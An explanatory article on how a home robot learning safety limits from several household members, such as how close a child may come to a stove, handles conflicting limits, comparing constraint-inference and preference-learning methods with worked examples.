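# Conflicting and household-specific safety norms when several people teach a robot

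## What does it mean for household members to show a robot different safety limits?

A home robot does physical work in people's homes. Vacuum cleaners are the familiar kind, and engineers are also building robots that tidy, carry and cook. A manufacturer can program some of a robot's behaviour at the factory, but much depends on the home, such as where the knives go, which door stays shut and how near a child may come to the oven. The robot can learn these things from the people around it through demonstrations and corrections. In a demonstration, a person shows the robot how to act by guiding its arm, steering it remotely or doing the job while the robot watches. In a correction, a person uses a word, a touch or a control to change what the robot does while it is working.

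A demonstrator is a person whose behaviour the robot learns from. Many homes have more than one, and they may set different limits on what is safe. Differences in taste are a small problem, since a robot can fry one egg soft and the next one hard. It is harder to accommodate different safety limits because one action affects everyone present. When a child is standing near a lit burner, the robot can't carry on for one person and stop for another.

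No published experiment appears to have trained a robot using input from members of one real household who held different safety limits. The available evidence comes from related work on simulated demonstrators, crowd preferences, robots with several users, and shared smart homes. Evidence on whether people who live together differ on safety at all comes mostly from research on parents that did not involve robots.

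### Constraints, limits and safety filters

A constraint is a condition that the robot must not break, whatever its task. For example, "Do not keep cooking while a child is close to the stove" applies whether the robot is making soup or caramel. The limit is the value at which the constraint takes effect, here the child's distance from the stove. A norm is a rule that people expect one another to follow. A robot may represent a norm as a constraint, but family members can share the norm that children stay away from the stove and still disagree about the limit.

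Rules also vary in scope. A universal rule is a safety rule that should hold for every user in every home. A household rule holds for everyone in one home but need not hold in others. A personal rule is one that only one member of the household holds.

The standard formal description of a robot under constraints is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states (everything about the kitchen that matters at one moment, such as where the child is and whether the burner is on), actions (stir, wait, turn off the burner), and probabilities for which state comes next when the robot takes a given action. A reward scores each step by how well it serves the task. Finally there is a forbidden set $F$, which contains every combination of state and action that would break the constraint. The robot looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that solves

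$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad (s_t,a_t)\notin F\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The robot's goal is to earn as much reward as possible without ever entering the forbidden set.

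The forbidden set has to contain state-action pairs because the robot does not control the child. If the set contained only states, a four-year-old running up to the stove would make the robot violate the limit whatever it did next. The robot can control whether it keeps cooking once the child is there.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form, in which each state-action pair has a cost and the expected total cost must stay at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. The forbidden set $F$ is the special case where every pair in $F$ has a cost of 1, every other pair has a cost of 0, and $\epsilon$ is zero. This is a hard constraint, because no cost is negative and so any chance of a breach would raise the expected total above zero. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the robot may incur a high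 cost on some occasions as long as the average stays within the threshold. A parent who says "never" presumably wants a hard constraint. Two parents could also agree on the distance but disagree about $\epsilon$, if only one of them accepts an occasional lapse.

A safety filter sits between the robot's planning and its motors. It checks each planned action and blocks or alters any that would break a constraint. Suppose the robot is about to stir a pot and the child is 0.8 m from the stove. A filter that requires the child to be at least 1.0 m away blocks the action, while one that requires only 0.5 m allows it. The filter can only be as good as the limit it is given, and when a household holds several limits, it is not obvious which one to use.

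### Why people teach constraints by example

Typing a safe distance into an app is sometimes simpler than demonstrating it, but Liu and colleagues point out that people often can't write the constraint down, particularly when it changes with time and context or depends on their own experience. In their example, a car merging onto a highway can accept a small gap to the next car in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but the same gap is dangerous at speed and in bad weather. Similarly, a parent who would never leave a child beside a pan of hot oil may not mind the same child beside a pan of rice that came off the heat ten minutes ago. Few parents could list the safe distance for every pan and temperature, but they can act sensibly in each situation, and a robot can record what they do.

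Constraint inference, also known as inverse constraint learning, works out an unstated rule from a record of behaviour that respects it. Liu and colleagues explain it with a grid on which an agent wants the shortest path to a goal. With no constraint, the agent plans to go straight there. The expert takes extra steps to go around a certain region, so the agent concludes that the region must be off limits. It plans again with that region closed, compares its new path with the expert's, and repeats the process until the two match.

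A robot rewarded only for making dinner would keep stirring when a child approached the stove, because stopping takes time. If a parent halts it every time the child comes near, the task's reward doesn't explain the delay, so the robot infers a constraint that does. This inference requires knowing the reward. Someone who halts the robot because they enjoy cooking slowly would leave the same record as someone with a safety limit, and in general many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. Most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known, which is a fairly strong assumption for a family cooking dinner.

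If the robot correctly infers a safety limit, such as a minimum distance between child and stove, it can apply that limit to other tasks. A robot that has only copied a parent's movements while making soup has little to go on when it makes pancakes on a different burner. Corrections help where demonstrations are hard to produce. Demonstrations depend on people being able to operate the system themselves, as Liu and colleagues note. Few grandparents could steer a robot arm around a boiling pot, but any of them can shout "stop", and in a growing body of work, systems learn from human interventions instead of demonstrations.

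Nearly all of this work assumes one expert with one set of constraints. Liu and colleagues class 14 of the 18 methods in their summary table as single-agent methods. A robot that applied one of these to a whole family's demonstrations would be pooling them, that is, fitting one constraint as if one person had given them all. The result may be a limit that nobody in the family holds.

### A stove, a child and three limits

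For example, three people in a household might teach a robot that cooks while a four-year-old moves about the kitchen. Person A lets the robot continue only if the child is at least 1.5 m from the stove, while person B requires at least 1.0 m and person C at least 0.5 m. These numbers and the numbers of demonstrations below are invented.

The robot sorts distances into five bands. A distance that falls exactly on a boundary belongs to the farther band.

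| Child's distance from the stove | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | stop | stop | stop |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m | stop | stop | continue |
| 1.0 to 1.5 m | stop | continue | continue |
| 1.5 to 2.0 m | continue | continue | continue |
| over 2.0 m | continue | continue | continue |

A has given nine demonstrations, B four and C one. In each, the person supervises the robot while it cooks, and the robot records how far away the child is and whether the person lets the work continue. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the child passes through all five distance bands every time and that nobody makes a mistake. Real demonstrations would be less complete. For example, if the child had stayed at the far end of the room throughout C's only demonstration, the robot would not have learned how close the child can come before C stops the work.

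The counts of nine, four and one reflect who spends time in the kitchen with the robot and are not evidence of who is right.

All three people stop the robot when the child is within half a metre and let it work when the child is beyond a metre and a half. They disagree only in the two bands between. Their forbidden sets are also nested, since B forbids everything C forbids, and A forbids everything B forbids. A robot that followed A would therefore never break B's or C's constraint, though it would stop more often than either of them thinks necessary. Other household conflicts are not nested. If one parent wants the kitchen door shut to keep the child out and the other wants it open to hear the child, no position of the door satisfies both.

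New Mexico DHSEM's *Cooking safety*, an advice page from the state's emergency-management department, recommends a "kid-free zone" of at least three feet (0.91 m) around the stove. *Make Your Own Kid-Free Zone Marker*, a cut-out sheet for children from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), uses the same distance. B's limit is close to this figure, A's limit is about 60 cm larger, and C's would let the child come about 40 cm inside the zone.

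### Do people who live together differ on safety?

The hazard in the example is common. *Risk factors for cooking-related burn injuries in children, WHO Global Burn Registry* (Puthumana, Ngaage and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 2,957 burn patients under 19. Cooking was involved in 974 cases, or 32.9%, and half of those children were two or younger. *Burns in Early Childhood* (Pelizzo, Calcaterra and colleagues, 2025), a review, reports that scalds from hot liquids make up over 60% of burns in children under five in high-income countries. Typically someone spills the liquid, or the child pulls the container down. These causes matter for the choice of constraint, because a minimum distance from the stove works well when a child reaches for a pot handle but doesn't stop a robot from carrying boiling water across the room.

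Some evidence links keeping children away from cooking with fewer burns. *Physical injuries and burns among refugees in Lebanon* surveyed 750 refugee households, and 227 said they could not keep children out of the cooking area while someone was cooking. Of these, 25.6% reported a burn to a member of the household, compared with 14.9% of the others. Most of the families cooked inside tents, and households that could not keep children out may have been worse off in other ways, so the difference does not isolate the effect of distance. These burn figures also don't record which adult was in charge or what that adult's limit was, so evidence of disagreement within a family has to come from studies of parents.

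None of the studies below asked each member of a family how close to a hot stove they would let a child come. The closest is a ramp experiment in *Ensuring Safety and Providing Challenge* (Ishak, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2007), with 34 couples from New York City who each had an 11-month-old who could crawl but not yet walk. Mothers and fathers came into the laboratory one at a time and adjusted the ramp by remote control, without seeing the angle in degrees. Each parent set the steepest slope they thought the baby could crawl down, the steepest they thought the baby would try, and the steepest they would permit while they were "all the way across the room". They set each slope four times. The third slope is a limit in much the same sense as the distances at the stove, because each parent separately gave a number for the same child.

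On average, parents permitted slopes of 21.9°, slightly less than the 23.9° they thought the baby could manage. Ishak and colleagues calculated a margin for each parent by subtracting believed ability from permitted slope. The margin is negative if parents forbid slopes they think the baby could manage, and positive if they would permit slopes they think are too steep. Five mothers and 14 fathers had a positive margin. Both parents leaned towards safety in 17 couples and towards challenge in two. In the other 15 couples the parents differed, and the mother was usually the more cautious one.

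Seventeen couples in agreement on safety may sound like a fair amount of consensus, but it is what chance alone would produce. Twenty-nine of the mothers and 20 of the fathers leaned towards safety. If one shuffled them and paired strangers, one would expect about 17 pairs in which both did so and about two in which neither did. The correlation between the margins of mother and father was 0.04, which is as good as nothing. (With 34 couples this is a rough estimate, and by the usual formula a true correlation of up to about 0.37 would still be compatible with it.)

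Parents were somewhat imprecise in setting the ramp with the remote control, but apparently not enough to hide a strong agreement within couples. They chose steeper slopes when the ramp started out vertical than when it started out flat, and more than half of the mothers and more than half of the fathers gave at least one set of answers that put them on the challenge side. But a typical parent's four answers to the same question varied by only 11 or 12% of their average, or two or three degrees, and averaging the four reduces that variation further. The margins varied considerably more from one parent to another, with a standard deviation of 5.4° among mothers and 7.0° among fathers.

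The disagreements were mostly small, though. More than nine in ten parents permitted a slope within 10° of what they thought the baby could do, and only one, a father, went far beyond it, by 24°. The parents were also answering a question about an imaginary descent, and nearly all of them had college degrees. Parents' decisions could differ either more or less when the baby is actually at the top of the slope.

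A larger study, *Parents' Perception of Risk in Play* (Ryan, Stockill and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 88 pairs of caregivers in England, nearly all of them the mother and father of the same child. The children were just under four on average, almost exactly the age in the stove example. Each caregiver looked at 12 pictures of activities, such as carving a pumpkin or riding a quad bike, imagined their own child wanting to do each one alone, and rated the risk from 1 to 10. Total scores, which could range from 12 to 120, averaged 73.3 for mothers and 64.0 for fathers. Differences in anxiety did not account for the gap.

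Ryan and colleagues do not report how closely the two parents of a child agreed, but it can be estimated from their figures. Their test statistic implies that the gap between mother and father, which averaged 9.3 points, had a standard deviation of about 17.5. Together with the spread among mothers and among fathers, this puts the correlation within pairs at about 0.26. That is more agreement than on the ramp, but one parent's score still does not predict the other's well. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the father was the more worried parent in about three pairs out of ten, and a robot that assumed mothers to be strict and fathers lenient would be wrong about those families. The average gap is also in some doubt, since Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work by Olsen and colleagues that found no difference between mothers and fathers in general attitudes to risky play and injury.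 Ryan and colleagues suggest that parents may share a belief in the benefits of risky play and still judge a particular activity differently.

Rating a picture is also different from setting a limit, because two people can both rate something 7 out of 10 and still disagree about whether to allow it. Separated parents could take part, so not every pair shared a home.

*When Parents and Grandparents Disagree* (2020), a Mott Poll report from the University of Michigan's children's hospital, drew on a national sample of 2,016 American parents. Among those whose child saw a grandparent at least occasionally, 6% reported major disagreements over parenting and 37% reported minor ones. Discipline was the most common subject, at 57%, while health and safety was at 25%. The accompanying commentary mentions grandparents who will not put a baby to sleep on its back or use a booster seat in the car. Parents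 more often found grandparents too soft than too tough, but many complained of both.

When parents in the poll asked a grandparent to follow their rules, 47% of the grandparents changed their behavior, 36% agreed but carried on as before, and 17% refused. The 36% pose a problem for a robot that learns by watching, because the family has apparently agreed on a rule while one member keeps demonstrating a different one. However, only parents answered the poll, and the grandparents may not live in the household.

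Researchers followed nine households for two weeks as they lived with a Roomba vacuum cleaner, using a questionnaire at three points and 18 interviews. They concluded that members of a household tend to share an opinion of the robot even when their individual experiences with it differ. That is plausible, but it concerns how people perceive a small vacuum cleaner. Members of a family could all like their cooking robot and still show it different safety limits.

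Together, the studies of parents suggest that members of a household will have different limits, and that a robot cannot infer much about one member's limit from another's. The studies do not show how far apart the limits would be at a stove, so a spread from 0.5 m to 1.5 m could be typical or extreme.

### Why two demonstrations may differ

If A stops the robot when the child is 1.4 m away and C lets it continue at 0.6 m, their behavior has at least five possible explanations. The most obvious is that they hold different rules.

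- They may hold different norms. A thinks that nobody should cook with a child within a metre and a half, would say so if asked, and would object to C's behaviour. C thinks half a metre is enough.

- They may have different goals. C may want the child near the stove in order to teach the child to cook, while A only wants dinner on the table. Parents in the ramp study who permitted slopes beyond the baby's ability were not necessarily careless, and Ishak and colleagues describe such choices as a way of encouraging motor development.

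- They may have different knowledge of the child. In the ramp study, the parent's belief about how well the baby could crawl was the only factor in the final analysis that predicted the permitted slope. Two parents with the same rule, "nothing steeper than the baby can handle", would set different limits if one of them thought the baby a better crawler. More general knowledge may matter as well. Guilfoyle (2012), in *Supervision to Prevent Childhood Unintentional Injury*, found that knowledge of child development, in combination with confidence in one's own ability as a parent, predicted how closely mothers said they supervised. The effect was small, about 6% of the variation, and did not show up for fathers.

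- The situation may have been different. Perhaps A was deep-frying and C was warming milk. The adult's own attention varies too. Parents of under-fives in the interview study *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home* ranged from those who claimed to watch their children "like a hawk" to those who kept half an eye on them and took silence as a cue to check. Many said that cooking and cleaning got in the way, especially lone parents and parents of two or more. The same person might stop the robot at 1.5 m when alone with two children and at 1.0 m when another adult is in the room.

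- They may differ in skill. Suppose that B, whose limit is 1.0 m, is slow to find the stop button, and that the child is walking towards the stove at one metre per second. A delay of half a second means that the robot stops when the child is at 0.5 m. In the robot's record, B now looks exactly like C.

Household members disagree about the rule itself only when their norms differ, so the right remedy depends on why they showed the robot different limits. If C has misjudged how far the child can reach, A can tell C. If B is slow to press the button, B needs a better button or a robot that allows for the delay. It is often impossible to tell from the recorded distances alone which reason applies, and a robot that treats every difference as a difference in norms will attribute rules to people who do not hold them.

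## What does a robot learn if it treats everyone as one demonstrator?

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and ignore who gave which demonstration. If it pools the demonstrations from A, B and C, the limit it learns will depend largely on how its inference method treats behaviour that breaks a rule. If the method assumes that demonstrators make no mistakes, the most permissive person sets the limit for everyone, but if it allows for mistakes, it can treat someone's considered judgement as a slip.

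### How maximum-likelihood inference works

Many later methods start from a derivation that Scobee and Sastry gave in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The robot begins with a model of its surroundings, a known reward and no constraints. It assumes that people usually choose rewarding behaviour but don't always find the best plan. The probability that a demonstrator produces a trajectory $\xi$, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is then

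$$P(\xi\mid F)=\frac{1}{Z(F)}\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\xi).$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person pursues it. At $\beta=0$ the person picks among the permitted trajectories at random, and a larger $\beta$ makes higher-reward ones more likely. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_F(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory stays out of the forbidden set $F$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $Z(F)$, the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one.

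If the record $D$ contains $N$ independent demonstrations, their joint probability is the product

$$P(D\mid F)=\frac{1}{Z(F)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D}e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\xi).$$

The robot looks for the forbidden set that is most probable given the record. If all candidates are equally plausible beforehand, then by Bayes' rule this is the set that makes the record most likely. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so $F$ affects the likelihood in only two ways. If $F$ forbids anything in the record, one factor in the product is zero, and so is the likelihood. Otherwise the likelihood grows as $Z(F)$ shrinks, and $Z(F)$ shrinks when $F$ removes trajectories, especially rewarding ones. The most probable forbidden set therefore removes as much as possible of what an unconstrained person would probably do, without removing anything that a demonstrator did.

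Without further restrictions, this would make the robot forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by giving it a list of small candidate constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature (a property that several states or actions can share). The robot discards any candidate that a demonstration violates. From the rest, it adds the one that would eliminate the largest share of unconstrained behaviour. It then recalculates the shares and repeats until another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that it always eliminates at least about 63% as much behaviour as the best set of the same size would. Liu and colleagues describe a closely related version that explicitly penalises the number of constraints.

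Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated grid and then on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. From the pooled walks, it correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. Pooling did no harm here because the obstacle was in the same place for all 16 people, whereas A, B and C have different limits at the stove.

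### The most permissive person sets the limit

Scobee and Sastry warn that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive one. They were concerned about failed attempts left in the data. In a household, this means the robot treats anything one person did as permitted for everyone.

The stove example shows this with small numbers. This simplified version leaves out B's demonstrations for now. From each of the others, the robot keeps one moment when it was cooking and the person let it continue. In A's nine moments, the child is in one of the two farthest bands, beyond 1.5 m. In C's one moment, the child is in the second band, between 0.5 and 1.0 m. The robot considers four possible rules: no limit, A's limit, B's limit and C's limit. It assumes that under each rule, such a moment is equally likely to fall in any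 band the rule permits.

| Candidate limit | Permitted bands | Likelihood if nobody makes mistakes | Likelihood if 5% of behaviour breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | $(1/5)^{10}\approx 1.0\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.5 m | 4 | $(1/4)^{10}\approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$ | $5.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1.0 m | 3 | 0 | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1.5 m | 2 | 0 | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ |

In the third column, C's single moment gives both A's own limit of 1.5 m and the 1.0 m limit a likelihood of zero, so the best remaining limit is 0.5 m. Ninety more demonstrations from A would not change this. The result would also be the same whether C believed 0.5 m was enough or was slow to press the stop button.

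In this example, the robot searched only for a distance limit. If it could forbid each band separately, it would also forbid the third one, from 1.0 to 1.5 m, because no moment in the record falls there. That would raise the likelihood to $(1/3)^{10}$, about 18 times the likelihood under the 0.5 m limit, but the child could then stand at 0.7 m or 1.7 m and not at 1.2 m. The pooled constraint would be too strict where nobody happened to go, as well as too loose where one person went. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extended the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, reports a similar result in simulation. The first few constraints greatly improved the fit to 100 demonstrations, but the sixth was false and lay right at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

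An earlier method might at least have detected the conflict between A and C. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for trajectories that would have scored better on the expert's objective than the demonstrated one, and assume that the expert avoided them because they were unsafe. They then solve for a forbidden set consistent with both the safe and the unsafe trajectories. Carrying on with the child at 0.8 m would have scored better for A than stopping, so it would count as unsafe, but it would also count as safe because C did exactly that. If the search found this trajectory, no forbidden set would fit both labels, and that failure would probably be more useful to the family than a confident answer of 0.5 m.

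### Allowing for mistakes

People make mistakes, so a robot should presumably not treat a single moment as proof. Suppose it assumes that 5% of behaviour breaks the rule and is spread evenly over the forbidden bands. The 1.5 m limit is now favoured over the 0.5 m limit by about 36 to 1, as the last column of the table shows, and the robot treats C's demonstration as an error.

Under the 1.5 m limit, each of the two permitted bands has a probability of $0.95/2=0.475$, while under the 0.5 m limit each of the four has $0.95/4=0.2375$. Each of A's moments doubles the odds in favour of 1.5 m, so nine of them multiply the odds by 512. C's moment has a probability of $0.05/3\approx0.017$ under the 1.5 m limit and 0.2375 under the 0.5 m limit, so it divides the odds by 14.25, leaving about 36 to 1. A second moment like C's would reduce them to about 2.5 to 1. After a third, the robot would favour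 0.5 m by nearly 6 to 1 and adopt C's limit for everyone.

This resembles a majority vote, except that one of C's moments offsets almost four of A's, because A's behaviour is compatible with every limit in the table and C's only with the loosest. If all four of B's moments fell between 1.0 and 1.5 m, the robot would choose 1.0 m, even though A supplied nine of the 14 moments in the record.

The result also depends on the assumed error rate of 5%. If the robot assumed 1%, C's first demonstration would leave the odds at about 7 to 1 in favor of A's limit. Below roughly 0.15%, the odds would favor C's limit. An engineer who picks this number as a routine technical setting is in effect choosing between two family members' limits.

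### Neural, soft and Bayesian versions

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. A robot with cameras can't list every state of a kitchen, so later work in this line represents the constraint with a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that alternates between training a policy to earn reward under the current constraint and training the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the policy visits from those the expert visits.

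With pooled data, such a classifier produces something like the majority effect. In the example, a tenth of the demonstrated moments fall between 0.5 and 1.0 m, while an unconstrained robot with no preference among the five bands would spend a fifth of its time there. Given equal numbers of moments from the demonstrations and the robot, an ideal classifier would give a two-thirds probability that a moment in this band came from the robot. Whether the robot then treats the band as forbidden depends on the chosen cut-off.

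In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn a soft constraint, which has to hold only on average. Their method repeatedly finds the best policy under the current cost function, then raises the cost of that policy while keeping the expert's average cost within the threshold. They intended the leeway in a soft constraint to allow for noisy sensors and occasional violations by an expert.

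Suppose each moment of cooking with the child inside 1.5 m counts as 1, every other moment counts as 0, and the threshold for the average is 0.1. The pooled record meets this threshold exactly, since one moment in ten breaks A's limit. The robot could conclude that it must keep to 1.5 m nine times out of ten. This rule describes neither A nor C, because A never allows an exception and C doesn't think one is needed. The robot might also use up its exceptions while A is in charge.

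The method in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, infers a probability distribution over constraints and can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. (The 2022 journal version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, includes a "hierarchical" variant, but the hierarchy is of regions of the environment, not groups of people.) With the four candidate limits above, equal prior probabilities and a 5% error rate, 93% of the probability is still on 1.5 m after C's first demonstration. After C's third, 76% is on 0.5 m and 13% on 1.5 m.

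These percentages measure the robot's uncertainty about which single limit is true, not how divided the household is. More data would remove that uncertainty even if the people still disagreed. If A gave 90 demonstrations and C gave 10, in the same bands as before, the odds for 1.5 m over 0.5 m would rise from 36:1 to more than $10^{15}$:1, and the robot would treat every one of C's demonstrations as almost certainly wrong.

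A robot may also discard the distribution. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that earlier Bayesian work approximates the distribution and then returns the mean constraint as its estimate. After C's third demonstration, the mean of the four limits would be about 0.59 m, which does not match any person's limit.

Two later Bayesian methods get more information from people. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a user rank groups of demonstrations, which allows for violations of different severity. In a household, though, A and C would rank the groups differently, so the family would first have to agree on who does the ranking. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws several possible constraints from the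 distribution to find what the demonstrations leave uncertain, then uses the result to gather more informative demonstrations. This would help if the robot had never seen the child at 1.2 m, but not if A had stopped it at a distance where C had let it continue.

### Why varied tasks help only if the constraint is shared

The tendency to forbid whatever nobody happened to do is a problem even with one demonstrator. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) addressed it with demonstrations of several tasks. They reasoned that a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, so every task provides evidence about the same constraint.

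They set the problem up as a game. For each task, one player looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. An opposing player then chooses the constraint that most penalises the resulting policies relative to the experts. Because this player uses data from all tasks, it is less likely to forbid something merely because the experts had no reason to do it in one task.

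In the main multi-task experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze from the left side to one of the cells on the right. It could pass through the walls, but doing so broke the constraint. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking their average or maximum didn't work either. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. Kim and colleagues call this constraint "tighter", meaning closer to the truth, although it forbids less than the single-task version.

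This is good evidence that variety corrects over-strict constraints, at least in simulation, where the experts were computer policies trained on the true constraint. It works because an expert never crosses a real wall, so each new cell an expert visits must be free. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the safety constraint is the same in every task, and their algorithm allows only constraints under which every task's expert has an average cost of zero or less.

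At the stove, that assumption lets C's demonstration remove A's limit, just as a new route through the maze removes a false wall. A constraint that attaches a positive cost to cooking with the child between 0.5 and 1.0 m away would give C's one recorded moment a positive cost, so the algorithm would discard the constraint. Ten different recipes under A's supervision should bring the robot closer to A's limit, but the same ten recipes under ten different people would bring it closer to the most relaxed person's limit.

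Even with a shared constraint, the demonstrations may need to vary a lot. To guarantee that the robot finds the exact constraint, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must restrict each expert. The stove example has five distance bands and two actions, continue and stop, so it would need ten policies. The researchers consider exact recovery too ambitious and instead prove that, with enough tasks drawn from the same source, the robot will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from that source.

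### Safe sets built from several demonstrators

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting that is closer to a household in one respect, since the demonstrators may want different things and the robot doesn't need to know what. The method describes each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as how much time it spends in each situation. It then treats every mixture of these averages as safe and everything else as unsafe. The mixtures are provably safe because, if two policies keep their expected costs within the thresholds, any mixture of the two does as well.

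In simulated grids, the method consistently produced safe policies. None of the methods that infer rewards did, including one that inferred a reward from each demonstration and averaged them. In a driving simulator, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With fewer, it sometimes found no solution and fell back on a default controller that kept the car stopped before the intersection. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of what it has seen may perform very badly on a new task. This is a real drawback, although a household can more easily live with a robot that sometimes refuses to cook than with one that cooks next to a child.

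The more serious problem for a household is that adding a demonstrator can only enlarge the safe set. In A's demonstration, the child spends none of the cooking time between 0.5 and 1.0 m from the stove. In C's, the child spends a quarter of it there, if the time is spread evenly over the four bands that C permits. Once the robot includes C, it treats any share from zero to a quarter as safe. The proof still holds for C's constraint but fails for A's, because it requires every demonstration to be safe, and C's was unsafe by A's standard. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption of safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

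More recent methods relax other assumptions but keep this one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, but gives all the groups the same hard constraints. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model of how the robot moves to generate slightly more rewarding variations on each demonstration. They count these variations as violations, on the assumption that the expert would otherwise have chosen them. From A's demonstrations, the method might generate a variation in which the robot keeps cooking while the child is at 0.8 m, and count it as a violation. It would also count the same behaviour as safe, because C demonstrated it.

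### What pooling does to people's stated preferences

The family could also teach the robot by answering questions. Developers often train language models this way, asking people which of two replies is better and fitting a single score to the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what this score represents when the answers depend on "hidden context", which is anything the learner can't see, such as who is answering. The evidence comes from proofs, a small synthetic experiment and language-model data, so it applies to robots by analogy.

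The standard model gives each option $a$ a score $u(a)$ and assumes people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $e^{u(a)}/(e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)})$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, they beat the others.

Suppose the robot asks people to compare the three limits two at a time. A prefers 1.5 m, then 1.0 m, then 0.5 m. B prefers 1.0 m, then 1.5 m, then 0.5 m, and C's order is the reverse of A's. If everyone answers equally often, 1.0 m wins an average of 67% of its comparisons, 1.5 m wins 50% and 0.5 m wins 33%. If they answer in the same proportions as they gave demonstrations, nine to four to one, A's first choice of 1.5 m comes out ahead with 79%, while 1.0 m wins 64% and 0.5 m wins 7%. People who spend more time with the robot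 have more influence on the result, although nobody in the family agreed to that.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a minor annoyance but greatly harms the others. A household could similarly outvote the one member who knows that the child has started grabbing pan handles. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also caution that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

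People may also have a reason to lie. If each person gives the same number of answers, A could falsely claim to prefer 0.5 m to 1.0 m and turn the win for 1.0 m into a three-way tie. People could manipulate pooled demonstrations in a similar way, because C needed only three demonstrations to change the limit for everyone.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the learner estimate a range of scores for each option, which is wide where people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a reply was and others how harmless, with no labels showing which standard each rater had used. In one version of the method, the replies explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data makes it possible to detect that the learner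 is mixing two standards.

They then tested the scores on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. A standard learner trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. Estimating a range did not by itself lower this rate, and in another version of the method the rate rose to 32%. When that version judged each reply by the very bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%.

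If a robot judged "keep cooking with the child at 0.8 m" by the lowest value in its range, it would match A's judgment, the opposite of what the hard-constraint method does. It would detect that people disagree about the action, but it still couldn't identify whose limit it was following.

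## Can a robot learn a separate limit for each person?

If the robot can identify who is supervising it, it can keep a separate record for each person and infer a limit from each record. In the stove example, the limits for A and C then each have to fit only that person's behaviour.

In the ten moments from the pooled case, each of A's nine has a probability of 1/2 under A's own limit, and C's one has a probability of 1/4 under C's. The likelihood of the whole record is then

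$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{9}\times\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{1}{2048}\approx 4.9\times10^{-4}.$$

The best single hard limit, 0.5 m, gave the record a likelihood of $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million, so the record is 512 times more likely under separate limits. The whole gain comes from A's nine moments, each of which becomes twice as probable when A's limit no longer has to fit C as well.

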